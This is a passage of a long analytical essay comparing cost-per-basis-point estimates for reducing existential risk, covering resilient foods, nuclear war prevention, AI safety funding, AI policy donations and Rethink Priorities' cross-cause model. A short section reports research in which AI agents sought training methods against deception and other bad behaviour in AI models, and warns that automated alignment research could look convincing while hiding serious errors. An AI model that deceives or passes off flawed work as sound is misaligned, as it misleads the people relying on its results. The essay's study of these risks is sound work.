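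The third factor is the chance that such a shortage leads to extinction. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so Grilo used one in a million. He then took the geometric mean of his result and an even lower one based on the history of wars, and got a final estimate of 5.93 × 10⁻¹² a year.

His first two factors give a 0.055% yearly chance of global food shortage, about a ninth of Sandberg's chance of full-scale war. His third factor, one in a million, is 70,000 times smaller than Sandberg's 7% and accounts for nearly all the difference between the two estimates. Substituting it for the 7%, with Sandberg's other inputs unchanged, lowers the war part of the food programme's estimated risk reduction from about 1,300 basis points per billion dollars to 0.019. This raises the cost of a basis point from about $760,000 to about $53 billion.

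Part of that gap comes from comparing extinction with a much broader kind of loss, but the one-in-a-million figure is also weakly supported. One commenter objected that a million years is how long a species lasts in general, while the calculation needs the chance of extinction during a famine. If the yearly chance is one in a million with or without the famine, the famine adds no risk. Grilo replied that humans are in the position of a typical mammal only when they are short of food, but that doesn't explain why a starving species should face the average risk.

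The climate scientist Luke Oman guessed that 150 million tonnes of soot would carry a 0.001% to 0.01% risk of extinction. Grilo thinks this is compatible with his own number because his threshold is much lower, but Oman's guess is 10 to 100 times as high as Grilo's.

Another commenter argued that a funder should average over the possibilities, including that the model is wrong. If there is a 10% chance that the true third factor is 1%, the average is at least 0.1%, which is a thousand times Grilo's figure and just above the level at which the next dollar for food beats AI safety. Grilo answered that a best guess can stay low despite uncertainty, and that he had already raised this factor to allow for things he hadn't thought of. He added that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament had put the yearly extinction risk at about 3.6 in a million. If they were right, his model would miss 99.9998%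 of the risk, which he would find really surprising. The commenter said it would not be surprising, because banks' models before 2008 had missed the mortgage crisis just as badly.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long thought nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly, objected that Grilo was measuring the wrong thing. A war that destroyed the NATO economies could leave China in control of the development of powerful AI, which Shulman thinks could make a permanent dictatorship much more likely. Such a war could also release secret stocks of biological weapons. Grilo sees these as reasons to work directly on AI and on the risk of dictatorship.

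If Shulman is right, existential risk is a better reason to prevent war than to prepare for the resulting famine. Food for neutral countries would save many lives, but it wouldn't restore the balance of power. A food programme might still help indirectly. One commenter expected countries that knew about resilient foods to be less likely to ban food exports, which could keep trade going and perhaps prevent a wider collapse. Grilo thinks distribution will be the main problem in most wars, though he accepts that producing more food would be crucial after the very largest wars.

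### What prevention might buy

There are few estimates of how much risk is removed per dollar spent on preventing nuclear war. Grilo cites one from the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research, which found that lobbying to limit nuclear arsenals removes 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ of nuclear risk per dollar. At a constant rate, a billion dollars would remove 90% of the risk. Grilo guessed that the true effect is a hundredth of this, or 0.9% per billion. If nuclear risk this century is 10 bp, as Ord estimates, that is a reduction of 0.09 bp per billion.

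The same centre estimated that a pilot study of a resilient food would be 14 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities at saving healthy years of life. Its estimate for lobbying was 5,250 times as cost-effective as those charities, or about 50 times after Grilo's discount. If only people alive now are counted, these estimates favour prevention over preparation, although governments already spend far more on prevention.

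*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, surveyed a much larger group and had them estimate the effects of specific policies. The 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters typically spent nine hours on the questions. The median expert put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 5%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The experts disagreed a lot, with the middle half of their answers running from 1% to 18.5%.

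Participants then estimated the effect of six policies:

- all nuclear-armed states ratify the treaty that bans nuclear tests
- they all carry out "failsafe reviews", which look for ways a weapon could go off by accident or by mistake
- they all join a secure network for talking to each other in a crisis
- seven of them stop producing material for bombs
- the US president loses the sole authority to launch
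- five of them limit the use of risky AI models in nuclear command systems

The median expert thought all six policies together would halve the risk, and the median superforecaster expected a fall of 42%. These are reductions of 250 bp from the experts' 5% estimate and 42 bp from the superforecasters' 1%. Participants were told to count only what the policies would cause, since countries that can agree on them are probably already on better terms.

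However, the study defined a catastrophe as more than 10 million deaths within five years, or about one person in 800. The Second World War killed roughly 80 million, and humanity recovered. As with epidemics, converting these figures into existential risk requires q, the chance that such a catastrophe becomes existential. The 42% and 7% in the resilient foods model can't be used as q, because they describe a full-scale war between the US and Russia, and many wars that kill more than 10 million people would be far smaller.

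The study also doesn't give a combined cost for the six policies, so the 250 bp reduction can't be converted into a reduction per dollar. If q is 1%, the policies reduce existential risk by 2.5 bp on the experts' estimates, and could cost up to $2.5 billion while still achieving at least 1 bp per billion dollars. On the superforecasters' estimates, they could cost up to $420 million.

The study allows a rough calculation for its two most popular policies. Participants estimated how likely each policy was to be adopted in the next few years, and how likely it would be if a nonprofit team had $500 million to promote it. The last column multiplies the increase in likelihood by the policy's effect and by the risk.

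| Policy and group | Chance without and with $500 million | Cut in risk | bp of catastrophe risk per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis network, experts | 15%, 25% | 25% | 25 |
| Crisis network, superforecasters | 10%, 18% | 15% | 2.4 |
| Failsafe reviews, experts | 15%, 30% | 20% | 30 |
| Failsafe reviews, superforecasters | 7%, 10% | 10% | 0.6 |

These products combine median answers to separate questions. The $500 million covers only promoting the policy, not the governments' own costs. A donor who ignores those costs can multiply the last column by q. If q is 1%, the experts' figures become 0.25 to 0.3 bp of existential risk reduction per billion dollars, and the superforecasters' figures become 0.006 to 0.024 bp.

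## AI safety: valuing the whole field and dividing by its cost

The AI safety figure in the resilient foods comparison came from a model of what one more researcher would add. In his analysis for SoGive, posted in July 2026, Sempere instead considers the whole AI safety community. He guesses how much existential risk it has removed, works out what it has cost, and divides the cost by the risk removed. The calculation has few enough inputs to do by hand.

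| Input | Low | High | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk removed so far | 0.01% (1 bp) | 2% (200 bp) | 14.1 bp |
| People in the field | 300 | 10,000 | 1,730 |
| Cost per person per year | $70,000 | $150,000 | $102,000 |
| Average career so far | 3 years | 7 years | 4.6 years |

Each middle value is the geometric mean of the low and high values, the usual midpoint for a range that covers several orders of magnitude. With these values, 1,730 people at $102,000 each per year for 4.6 years have cost about $810 million. Dividing that by the risk reduction of 14.1 basis points (bp) gives about $57 million per basis point, or 17 bp per billion dollars.

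Sempere used a Monte Carlo model, which repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges. His results run from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of about $27 million, or 37 bp per billion. That median is half the hand-calculated cost, apparently because of the distribution he used for the risk reduction. He recommends a beta distribution, which is confined to values between 0 and 1, for probabilities. One fitted to 0.01% and 2% has a median of roughly 0.3%, or 30 bp, and $810 million divided by 30 is $27 million.

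Sempere's staff and cost figures have some basis. 80,000 Hours had estimated that the field had 100 to 800 full-time workers in 2022, and he raised this because interest had grown since and some relevant research goes by other names. The risk reduction figure is his own judgement. He thought the effect was not completely insignificant, so it had to be above 0.01%. He was sure it was below 5%, and settled on 2% as a reasonable upper limit.

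### Why he starts with the whole field

Sempere wanted to use technical AI safety research as a benchmark for other grants, so that donors would fund the research instead of any project that reduces less risk per dollar. He had first considered the Long-Term Future Fund, but its returns diminish steeply, it spends only about an hour on each grant, and he thought its value varied too much from year to year. Paying talented PhD students to do safety research seemed steadier, and a donor could fund a lot of it.

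Valuing one of those students directly would mean multiplying the chance that the student's research agenda is correct by the chance that it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. Sempere thought the result would be too small to have an intuition about. Under his middle values, each person in the field has averted about 0.8 microdooms so far, which is less than a one-in-a-million chance of saving the world. Few people could say whether 0.8 is more plausible than 0.08, but it is a little easier to judge whether the whole field has removed more or less than 1% of existential risk.

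Valuing the whole field makes the question easier to think about, but it doesn't provide evidence. Someone who can't estimate what one researcher achieves may not be able to estimate what 1,730 achieve either.

### Why the mean cost is $94 billion

The model's mean cost is $94 billion per basis point, about 3,500 times the median. The model divides spending by risk reduction, so the cost becomes enormous when the reduction is close to zero. If a random draw puts the field's reduction at a millionth of a basis point, $810 million of spending comes to $810 trillion per basis point.

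A beta distribution fitted to such a lopsided range occasionally produces draws like that. The standard deviation of Sempere's results is $70 trillion, 750 times the mean, as one would expect if a single draw among half a million or more made up most of the total. The true mean of this kind of curve is infinite, so another run could give a very different number. We can therefore learn almost nothing about AI safety from the $94 billion figure.

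When the cost of a basis point (bp) of risk reduction is uncertain, dividing $1 billion by the mean cost understates the mean number of basis points that $1 billion buys. Suppose a basis point is equally likely to cost $10 million or $1 billion. The mean cost is $505 million, so the division gives about 2 bp. But $1 billion would buy 100 bp in the first case and 1 bp in the second, an average of 50.5 bp.

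The same thing happens in Sempere's model on a larger scale. Its mean is 136 bp per billion, while inverting the mean cost would give 0.011, more than 12,000 times less. A donor with a fixed sum to spend should use the mean of 136, because it is the average risk reduction the money buys. Draws in which the field achieved nothing count as nearly zero in that average. The mean is well above the median of 37 because a few draws combine a small field with a large effect.

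### The two outer thresholds

Sempere also worked out a low price that funders should be eager to pay and a higher one that they should refuse. Neither calculation requires an estimate of what any existing project achieves.

For the low price, he divided all the money available for reducing existential risk by all the risk. He estimated the money at $3 billion to $15 billion and the risk at 7% to 30% over roughly the next century. The middle values are $6.7 billion and 14.5% (1,450 basis points), which give $4.6 million per basis point. His model gives a median of $4.2 million per basis point and a mean of $5.4 million.

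Funders can afford every project that beats the price of $4.6 million per basis point. There are only 1,450 basis points of risk to remove, so together these projects can't cost more than $6.7 billion. Approving one therefore never means giving up a better one. Linch's friend used the same method in 2021. The price rises with the money available, and Sempere notes that with enough money it would stop being a valid threshold, because funders could eliminate the risk and have some left over.

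The high price comes from an imaginary "mega Manhattan project" that employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years at $20,000 to $200,000 a year. The middle values give a total of about $32 trillion, roughly a third of the world's annual output. Sempere assumed that the project would reduce existential risk from 100% to zero, or by 10,000 basis points, so each basis point would cost about $3.2 billion.

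He accepted that this limit on what a civilisation would pay doesn't strictly apply to a small group of donors, who might care more about the distant future. But he argued that a project costing more than the limit couldn't solve the problem even with all of humanity working on it, which he called "a loud warning sign of gross inefficiency".

| Threshold | Median price of one bp | Range | Decision |
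|---|---|---|---|
| All the money against all the risk | $4.2 million | $1.5 million–$13 million | Fund enthusiastically if the project is cheaper |
| AI safety research | $27 million | $1.8 million–$1.25 billion | Fund if the project is cheaper; otherwise fund AI safety |
| Civilisation-wide effort | $3.2 billion | $400 million–$23 billion | Reject if the project is more expensive |

The figure of $3.2 billion per basis point assumes that humanity is otherwise certain to be destroyed. With the 14.5% risk that Sempere used for the low threshold, the same $32 trillion effort could remove only 1,450 basis points, at $22 billion each. Open Philanthropy's last-dollar figure of $20 billion per basis point fails the test at $3.2 billion and narrowly passes it at $22 billion. A donor who thinks existential risk is nearer 15% than 100% should therefore be slower to reject a project that costs, say,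 $10 billion per basis point.

The problem with the AI safety benchmark is instead its wide range. The top is nearly 700 times the bottom, almost as large as the ratio between the other two medians. A project at $100 million per basis point costs more than the median but less than a large part of the range, so the benchmark is of little use to a donor judging that project.

The outer thresholds are also only as useful as the estimates compared with them. Using Sandberg's inputs, resilient foods cost about $760,000 per basis point and easily deserve enthusiastic funding. With the damage figure derived from Ord's estimate of nuclear risk, the cost rises to about $27 million, roughly the same as Sempere's median for AI safety.

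### Staff and money in 2025 and 2026

SoGive questioned all four inputs. It suspected that the field's effect and the cost per person could be higher than Sempere's ranges, the community smaller, and the average career so far much shorter. Newer figures give some support to its doubts about the community's size and the cost per person.

A 2025 count found about 1,100 full-time AI safety workers, up from about 400 in 2022. At least 700 of the positions are therefore less than three years old, so an average career of 4.6 years is unlikely. *Safety Research & Resources* divides the workers into about 600 in technical research and 500 in governance and policy.

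The count covers organisations that describe their work as AI safety, and readers reported both undercounts and overcounts. A researcher at one academic centre said the centre's figure was much too low and that many Chinese groups were missing. Someone at another centre said only about a quarter of the 25 people counted there worked on the relevant topics.

The AI companies are probably undercounted as well. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. The 2025 count had only 105 at the first three and none at xAI. Using Olson's number instead would raise the total to nearly 1,400, though it isn't clear what she counted as safety work. 80,000 Hours reportedly puts the number of people working on major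 AI risks at several thousand.

Funding has grown faster than staff. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The main philanthropic funders together gave roughly $550 million to AI safety in 2025, or about $500,000 for each of the 1,100 workers. That is several times Sempere's $70,000 to $150,000, partly because grants also cover expenses such as computing. The $500,000 figure excludes what companies and governments pay their own staff.

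The next table reruns the hand calculation and keeps the field's effect at 14.1 bp.

| Inputs | Cost of the field so far | Price of one bp | bp per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere's middle values | $810 million | $57 million | 17 |
| 1,100 people, other inputs unchanged | $520 million | $37 million | 27 |
| 3,000 people, other inputs unchanged | $1.4 billion | $100 million | 10 |
| 1,100 people, $500,000 a year, 3 years | $1.65 billion | $117 million | 9 |

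The last row probably overstates past costs, since the field had less money per person before 2025. Even so, all the updates together only double the cost per basis point. Over Sempere's full range of effects, from 200 basis points down to 1, the figure in the last row would range from $8 million to $1.65 billion.

Funders' plans for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion, though some of the money is probably counted twice. At $57 million per basis point, that spending would have to reduce risk by about 32 basis points, more than twice the reduction estimated for the field's whole history using the middle values. Some of the grants cover several years, including $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI, so treating the total as one year's spending somewhat overstates it. Even so, either the field is becoming much more effective or the cost of a basis point is rising.

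Sempere expected something like this. He wrote that SoGive would have to update or discard the benchmark if another billionaire fully funded all plausible technical safety research.

### What the next researcher adds

Sempere's model estimates the average achievement of everyone in the field, but a donor pays for the next person, who might achieve less. He responded to this objection by pointing to MATS, a programme that gives new AI safety researchers experienced mentors. He thought its researchers were probably at least as valuable as the field's average, because MATS selects carefully and seems to attract exceptional people.

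In one of the models in the forum post on microdooms, the 350 people then in the field together reduce existential risk by 10 percentage points, and a tenth of them account for 90% of the effect. The average researcher averts 286 microdooms, but the median researcher averts only 31, so a donor who pays for a typical person gets about a ninth of the average. A donor to MATS gets the average or better only if MATS can recognise the exceptional researchers before they have done the work.

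Another model in the post assumes that risk reduction grows with the logarithm of the number of people, and that 100,000 people would remove 20 percentage points of risk. Each added person then removes 20% ÷ (people already in the field × ln 100,000). That is 49 microdooms with 350 people in the field, about a sixth of the average, and 16 with 1,100.

The simplest model assumes that growing the field from 350 people to 10,000 would reduce risk by another 10 percentage points, with each added person contributing equally. This gives 10 microdooms per career. The table converts these estimates using the resilient foods paper's cost of $6 million per career.

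| Model | Microdooms per career | bp per billion |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10 | 17 |
| Logarithmic, 1,100 people | 16 | 26 |
| Unequal impact, median researcher | 31 | 52 |
| Logarithmic, 350 people | 49 | 82 |
| Unequal impact, average researcher | 286 | 477 |

The straight-line result, the AI safety figure in the resilient foods paper and the hand calculation from Sempere's inputs are all 17 bp per billion. This agreement is mostly coincidence, because Sempere was sure that the whole field had removed less than 5 percentage points of risk, while the unequal-impact model assumes 10, and the logarithmic model implies that the first 350 people had already removed about 10. The post's author called the models "extremely naive and simple", and they apply only if existential risk from AI is above 20%.

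A commenter argued for expecting less from a typical career because most research papers have little influence, someone else would have made many of the same discoveries later, and the effect of most research fades soon after publication. A career might also be much shorter than 40 years, which would cost $6 million at $150,000 a year. If powerful AI arrives in ten years, a career costs $1.5 million, and the same number of microdooms works out to four times as many bp per billion.

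The 2026 cost-effectiveness unit assumes that the next dollar for AI safety nonprofits does a tenth as much good as the average one. Applied to Sempere's middle values, that would raise the cost per basis point from $57 million to $570 million. Coefficient Giving finds that there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them". If so, money that brings capable people into the field could do better than a tenth of the average, while extra money for groups that can't hire might do worse. Experienced researchers who can supervise newcomers seem particularly scarce.

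### Whether the field has made things worse

All of these estimates assume that AI safety work reduces risk. Sempere wasn't sure that it had. By warning that AI could become extremely powerful, the AI safety community might have encouraged people who cared mainly about profit or power to build it. He noted that the rationality community, which overlaps heavily with the AI safety community, was involved in the creation of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these companies' success attracted imitators. Other critics worry that safety research gives companies and governments a false sense of security.

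His model counts only the field's positive effect, on the grounds that technical safety research is relatively harmless, so the field cannot increase risk in any of his random draws. But including a chance of harm can greatly change the cost per basis point. If there is a 60% chance that the field has reduced risk by 14.1 basis points and a 40% chance that it has increased risk by the same amount, the expected reduction is only 2.8 basis points, and each has cost about $290 million. At even odds, the expected reduction is zero.

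Sempere suggested three responses to the problem. A donor could fund only work that seems unlikely to do harm, such as interpretability, which studies what happens inside AI models. He admitted that such work could still draw attention to how powerful AI could be. A donor could also accept that some grants may backfire and assign them a lower expected value. Finally, the damage may already be done, because everyone now knows that AI matters and another safety researcher will hardly draw more attention to it.

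The last reply is the most convincing, especially now that companies are raising tens of billions of dollars for AI. But it weakens the case for judging new grants by the field's past. If the main harm can't be repeated, the next grant may be better than the historical average. But the early warnings can't be repeated either, and they may have been the most useful thing the field did.

### What money for AI policy might buy

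Few people have published per-dollar estimates for AI policy. The most detailed estimate is for the House campaign of Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, an AI safety law. In *Epistemic Spot Check*, Michael Dickens (2025) examined Eric Neyman's model of how donations would affect Bores's chances in the Democratic primary.

Neyman assumed that winning one more vote costs $300, so $300,000 would win 1,000 more votes. He estimated a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes. He then doubled the value of early money, because it attracts endorsements, and took off 10% in case opponents responded by spending more. With these adjustments, each percentage point of winning probability cost about $105,000.

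Dickens found the structure of Neyman's estimate very reasonable but replaced its single numbers with ranges. The middle 50% of his results ran from $36,000 to $380,000 per point. The cost of a vote mattered most, and he thought another five to ten hours of reading could narrow that estimate.

Neyman also estimated what a victory would be worth. He judged that wise decisions by the US government would make existential risk 5 percentage points lower than unwise ones, that Congress accounts for 10% of those decisions, and that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI. He then doubled the result to allow for higher offices Bores might hold later:

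5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%, or 2 bp

At $105,000 per percentage point, a basis point of risk reduction costs about $5.3 million, or 190 bp per billion. Dickens's range gives $1.8 million to $19 million. These prices are close to Sempere's threshold for enthusiastic funding, but Dickens's range covers only the election. He said a complete model would also have to show how a representative changes legislation and how legislation lowers the risk, but he deferred that work. If Bores made Congress 0.2% better instead of 2%, the price would be $53 million, about the same as the average in Sempere's model.

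*Update on the Alex Bores campaign* said the primary was due on 23 June 2026. A single election result can't show whether $105,000 changed the odds of winning by a percentage point, let alone test the 2 bp estimate.

Neyman also compared this with other policy work. His "admittedly wild guess" was that creating one career in AI governance costs $500,000 to $1 million, so $8.5 million would create about ten. He thought ten such careers were substantially less valuable than having Bores in Congress, though perhaps by less than a factor of ten. This implies that they would reduce risk by between 0.2 and 2 basis points, at roughly $4 million to $43 million per basis point.

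### If AI agents do the research

Most of these estimates treat human labour as the main cost, which may soon be wrong. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid experienced safety researchers. On all seven problems for which the researchers proposed methods, the agents found a better one, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because they could test and improve about 150 methods per problem while the humans submitted ideas they couldn't revise. Still, if agents at $4 an hour could do half of the field's work equally well, the labour cost of a basis point would fall by almost half.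 If they could do 90% of it, the cost would fall to about an eighth of its current level. Those savings ignore computing costs and assume that the agents can do the work that matters most for existential risk. Anthropic acknowledges that the failures in the experiment were narrow and that some failures are too rare or too new for anyone to have built a test for them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on tasks where people struggle to check the results, automated research could look convincing while containing serious errors that nobody notices. Such research could increase the risk if a company relied on it to release a dangerous system.

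## Rethink Priorities' model for comparing causes

A donor who hasn't settled on existential risk may also want to compare it with malaria nets or better conditions for farmed animals. Rethink Priorities (2023) built an online tool for such comparisons, called the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model. It scores every project in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted per $1,000, where one DALY is the loss of a year of full health. The team took its global health scores from evaluators such as GiveWell and put ranges around them, and it wrote a simulation to score existential risk projects.

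### How the simulation works

Users pick a project and enter a cost range, the chance that the project has no effect on the risk, the chance that any effect is harmful, and the size of the effect as a proportional cut in the yearly risk. They can also change the yearly risk of extinction in different future periods and the year at which the model stops counting.

The model then draws values from these ranges 150,000 times. Each run randomly determines whether the project works and whether a catastrophe happens. For example, the default AI "megaproject" costs at least $8 billion and has a 97.3% chance of no effect. If it does have an effect, there is a 70% chance that it lowers the risk and a 30% chance that it raises it. The increase is 30% as large as the reduction from a success. In 150,000 runs, the project lowers the risk about 2,835 times and raises it about 1,215 times. In most of those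 runs, the project still doesn't change whether a catastrophe happens. One user found that the megaproject made no difference in more than 99.6% of runs.

The team simulated failures individually so that donors could see how often their money would achieve nothing. A simpler model would instead multiply the benefit by the chance of success.

However, the average can depend on a handful of runs. One commenter explained that a project with a one-in-100,000 chance of averting extinction would do so in only one or two of 150,000 runs. When the team included a very long future in the model, the average swung between positive and negative from one batch of runs to the next and stabilized only after billions of runs. The commenter suggested calculating the chance of averting extinction directly and simulating only the value of survival. Michael Dickens, who helped build the model, had also wanted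 a more direct method, but the team lacked the capacity to write one.

The model draws each input independently, so it misses any correlations between them, and running more simulations can't correct this. Rethink Priorities warns that if projects are more likely to backfire in futures where humanity would spread quickly through space, their expected value could be massively negative.

### The default projects

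The table gives three of the defaults, with scores a user recorded soon after the launch. The last column converts each score to bp per billion, assuming that the whole score comes from averting extinction and that averting extinction gives 8 billion people another 300 to 1,000 years.

| Default project | Cost | Chance of no effect | DALYs averted per $1,000 | bp per billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
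| AI megaproject | $8–28 billion | 97.3% | 154 | 0.2–0.6 |
| Biosecurity portfolio | $15–30 million | 60% | 132 | 0.2–0.6 |
| Nanotechnology safety | $10–30 million | 90% | 73 | 0.1–0.3 |

The biosecurity figure is probably too high, because much of that project's score comes from preventing disasters that would not cause extinction. The model also includes a small AI project that reduces existential risk by between 0.01 and 0.55 bp. To achieve 1 bp per billion dollars, the project would have to cost no more than $10 million at the low end of that range, or $550 million at the high end.

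These numbers are illustrations. The team had planned to base the defaults on the best evidence and expert opinion, but its members couldn't agree on the values, so they used their own best guesses and told users to put "very little trust" in them. One reader noticed that a project to prevent natural disasters scored about as well as the two AI projects, which seemed absurd if natural extinction is extremely unlikely. A team member replied that smaller disasters also explained much of that score. Another reader expected people to rely on the defaults despite the warnings, and the team accepted this as a fair criticism.

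Sempere lists the AI megaproject among past estimates as a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, "or 1 basis point for $1.6M to $4M". But 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, so the cost would be $133 million to $333 million per basis point, about 83 times the quoted figures.

The model's inputs rule out the lower price of $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point (bp). At that price, the megaproject would have to reduce risk by 5,000 bp, half of the maximum possible, but it has only a 1.89% chance of reducing risk at all (2.7% × 70%). Even if success turned certain extinction into certain survival, the expected reduction would be 189 bp. With a project cost of $8 billion, that is $42 million per basis point.

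The 60 bp figure is also too high. The 0.6% comes from a forum comment in which a reader multiplied the defaults together, leaving out the chance of backfire. To lower the risk by 0.6 percentage points, the project would have to avert extinction in at least 0.6% of runs, but it changed the outcome in fewer than 0.4%. The 0.6% is therefore probably a relative reduction, which is also how the model defines an effect.

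That would fit the 0.2 to 0.6 bp per billion in the table, or roughly $1.6 billion to $5 billion per basis point. The mistake may have come from writing "million" instead of "billion". The intended price would then be $1.6 billion to $4 billion per basis point, and the project would remove 5 bp, which is 0.6% of a risk of about 8%. This is a guess, but the default megaproject certainly costs more than a few million dollars per basis point.

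One reader thought $8 billion should buy more than a 3% chance of success. A member of the team replied that alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) might be too hard for any amount of money to solve, or so easy that the money isn't needed. Even between those extremes, someone would have to persuade companies and governments to adopt the solution. The team member conceded that a few billion dollars would probably make some difference, for better or worse, so the chance of having an effect should perhaps be higher and the chance that the effect is good lower. Sempere's median for the AI safety community so far, 37 bp per billion, is at least 60 times the default for the megaproject.

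### The 1.5 basis point threshold

The most useful result doesn't depend on the model's defaults. *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (Clatterbuck, 2024) describes a study by Clatterbuck's colleague Laura Duffy, who asked how much risk a project must remove to beat other causes if only the next few generations count. Duffy counted the next 120 to 180 years and assumed that population and quality of life would stay roughly the same. She then compared twelve hypothetical $100 million projects with the Against Malaria Foundation.

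For a risk-neutral donor, who cares only about the average result, the threshold was about 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, or $667 million per basis point. Projects above it were at least ten times as cost-effective as malaria nets, and projects somewhat below it were roughly as cost-effective as nets.

The threshold can be checked by hand. Removing 1.5 bp of extinction risk saves 1.2 million of today's 8 billion people in expectation. If each person saved and the successors who take their place live a total of 150 years, $1 billion buys 180 million years of life, or 180 per $1,000. Duffy's figure for the nets was 19 DALYs per $1,000.

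The required risk reduction depends heavily on the choice of 150 years. A donor who counts only people alive now, with about 40 years left each, would need about 6 bp per billion to do ten times as well as the nets, while one who counts a thousand years would need about 0.24 bp.

Clatterbuck reports that researchers typically expect an effective project to reduce existential risk by 0.1 to 10 basis points per billion dollars. Most of the 2021 forum answers about the best work still available also fall in that range, so the two sets of estimates may not be independent. The threshold at which existential risk work becomes far better than malaria nets lies well inside the range, so donors who accept all of Duffy's assumptions can still disagree about whether the work meets it. The work easily meets it at Linch's lower cost of $100 million per basis point, but falls just short at Habryka's $1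 billion.

Farmed animal campaigns are harder for existential risk projects to match on cost-effectiveness. Using Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much chickens can suffer compared with humans, Duffy found that campaigns against cages avert the equivalent of 1,132 DALYs per $1,000. An existential risk project would have to remove almost 10 basis points of risk per billion dollars to match that. With much lower estimates of chickens' capacity to suffer, it would need to remove only about 0.6 basis points per billion.

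### Where the model stops counting

By default, the full model stops in 3023 and limits the population to what the Earth can support. It also assumes that a project changes risk for a few decades at most and has no effect on it afterwards. The model would therefore overestimate the value of a pause in AI development that only moved some danger from one decade to the next, as the team acknowledged, and underestimate the value of a project that made humanity permanently safer.

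One commenter thought that advanced AI might do that. A member of the team suggested setting the risk very low after the next century and treating the project as slightly raising the chance of reaching that period. Clatterbuck describes work by another colleague, Arvo Muñoz Morán, who found that the value of an effect depends strongly on how long it lasts. For example, a law that Congress overturns after five years is worth much less than one that lowers the risk for a century.

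One critic pointed out that the model's thousand-year cutoff is far too short for someone who cares about the whole future and several times too long for someone who cares about the next few generations. The team called the cutoff a compromise. Another critic, who thought the future could be worth as much as 10⁷⁰ happy human lives, said the model undervalued work on the long-term future by a factor of more than 10²⁰.

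The team agreed that the model underestimates the far future but replied that users can move the cutoff and choose how fast people colonise space and how many live around each star. This addresses the complaint about the cutoff, but a later cutoff makes another problem worse, because the model counts long-run effects only for existential risk projects. A malaria net gets a fixed score, even though the child it saves may have descendants. The model also omits the decades of local economic growth that cash grants may produce. Vasco Grilo, who compiled the list of funding bars, objected that extending the horizon raises only the scores of existential risk projects.

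Rethink Priorities answered that it had modelled the kind of value people usually claim for each cause. It said side effects are so uncertain that the choice of which ones to include might decide the result, so it preferred to offer a starting point for further thought. This defence is reasonable for a horizon of 150 years, over which most of the benefit of malaria nets is fairly well known. It is much weaker for a horizon of a million years, because the model counts the distant future only for existential risk work and will therefore favour that work almost automatically.

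The value of the distant future is also highly uncertain. Muñoz Morán found that a future in which humanity survives a brief dangerous period and then expands rapidly is 110 million times as valuable as one in which risk and value per century stay constant.

The model also leaves out every existential catastrophe except extinction, although the team often used the word "existential".

### How risk aversion changes the ranking

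Two of Duffy's invented projects look almost equally good to a risk-neutral donor. Each has a 90% chance of affecting the risk.

| | Safer project | Riskier project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an effect is good | 90% | 55% |
| bp per billion if it succeeds | 0.5–5 | 1–10 |
| Expected bp per billion | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| DALYs averted per $1,000 | 188 | 200 |

Some donors are especially averse to the risk that their money will achieve nothing or do harm. Even a slight aversion makes the riskier project worse than keeping the money. The safer project is still worthwhile, but most projects like it lose their tenfold advantage over malaria nets. This is a severe test because a project gets no credit for lowering the risk of a catastrophe unless it actually averts one.

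A less severe version counts lowering the probability as a benefit but penalises uncertainty about whether the project lowers or raises it. Under the milder of the two settings Duffy tried, the safer project is still more than ten times as good as the nets. The riskier project is still worth funding but is no longer ten times as good as the nets.

Other donors mainly want to avoid the worst outcomes for the world. Extinction is one of those outcomes, so this aim makes existential risk work more attractive relative to other causes. But Clatterbuck adds that these donors should worry even more about projects that might backfire, and that a long future full of misery could be worse than extinction.

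Duffy had to choose how strong each aversion should be. For the moderate level, she relied on her own intuitions and a Twitter poll in which people chose between saving ten lives for certain and taking a chance on saving 1,000. A risk-neutral person would take the gamble if the chance of success was above 1%. About a third of the risk-averse respondents wanted a chance above 5%, and she used that threshold as the standard.

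The default AI megaproject's score is sensitive to the same choices. It falls from 154 to as low as −56 under some of the model's risk-averse settings, while the biosecurity portfolio's score never falls below zero.

Clatterbuck tentatively applied these ideas to real work. Protective equipment and air filtration seem unlikely to make a pandemic worse, and they help even if no extreme pandemic comes. Searching for dangerous viruses might have a higher expected value, but people could misuse the results. She also thought that measures to prevent nuclear war could backfire, because it is hard to predict how governments will react to one another.

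The first kind of aversion seems the hardest to justify, because a foundation that wants humanity to survive has little reason to care whether its own grant made the difference. Clatterbuck found that aversion plausible for a while but became less inclined towards it. However, the project made her more averse to uncertainty, because she saw how often a high expected value depended on whether a guessed probability was one in 100,000, one in a million or one in a billion.

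### From projects to funds

Rethink Priorities has since developed a Cross-Cause Prioritization model, which it uses for its own Cross-Cause Fund and for Donor Compass, an online tool for donors. Because many donors give through funds, the newer model scores whole funds by the marginal cost-effectiveness of the work they support, rather than scoring individual projects as the 2023 model did.

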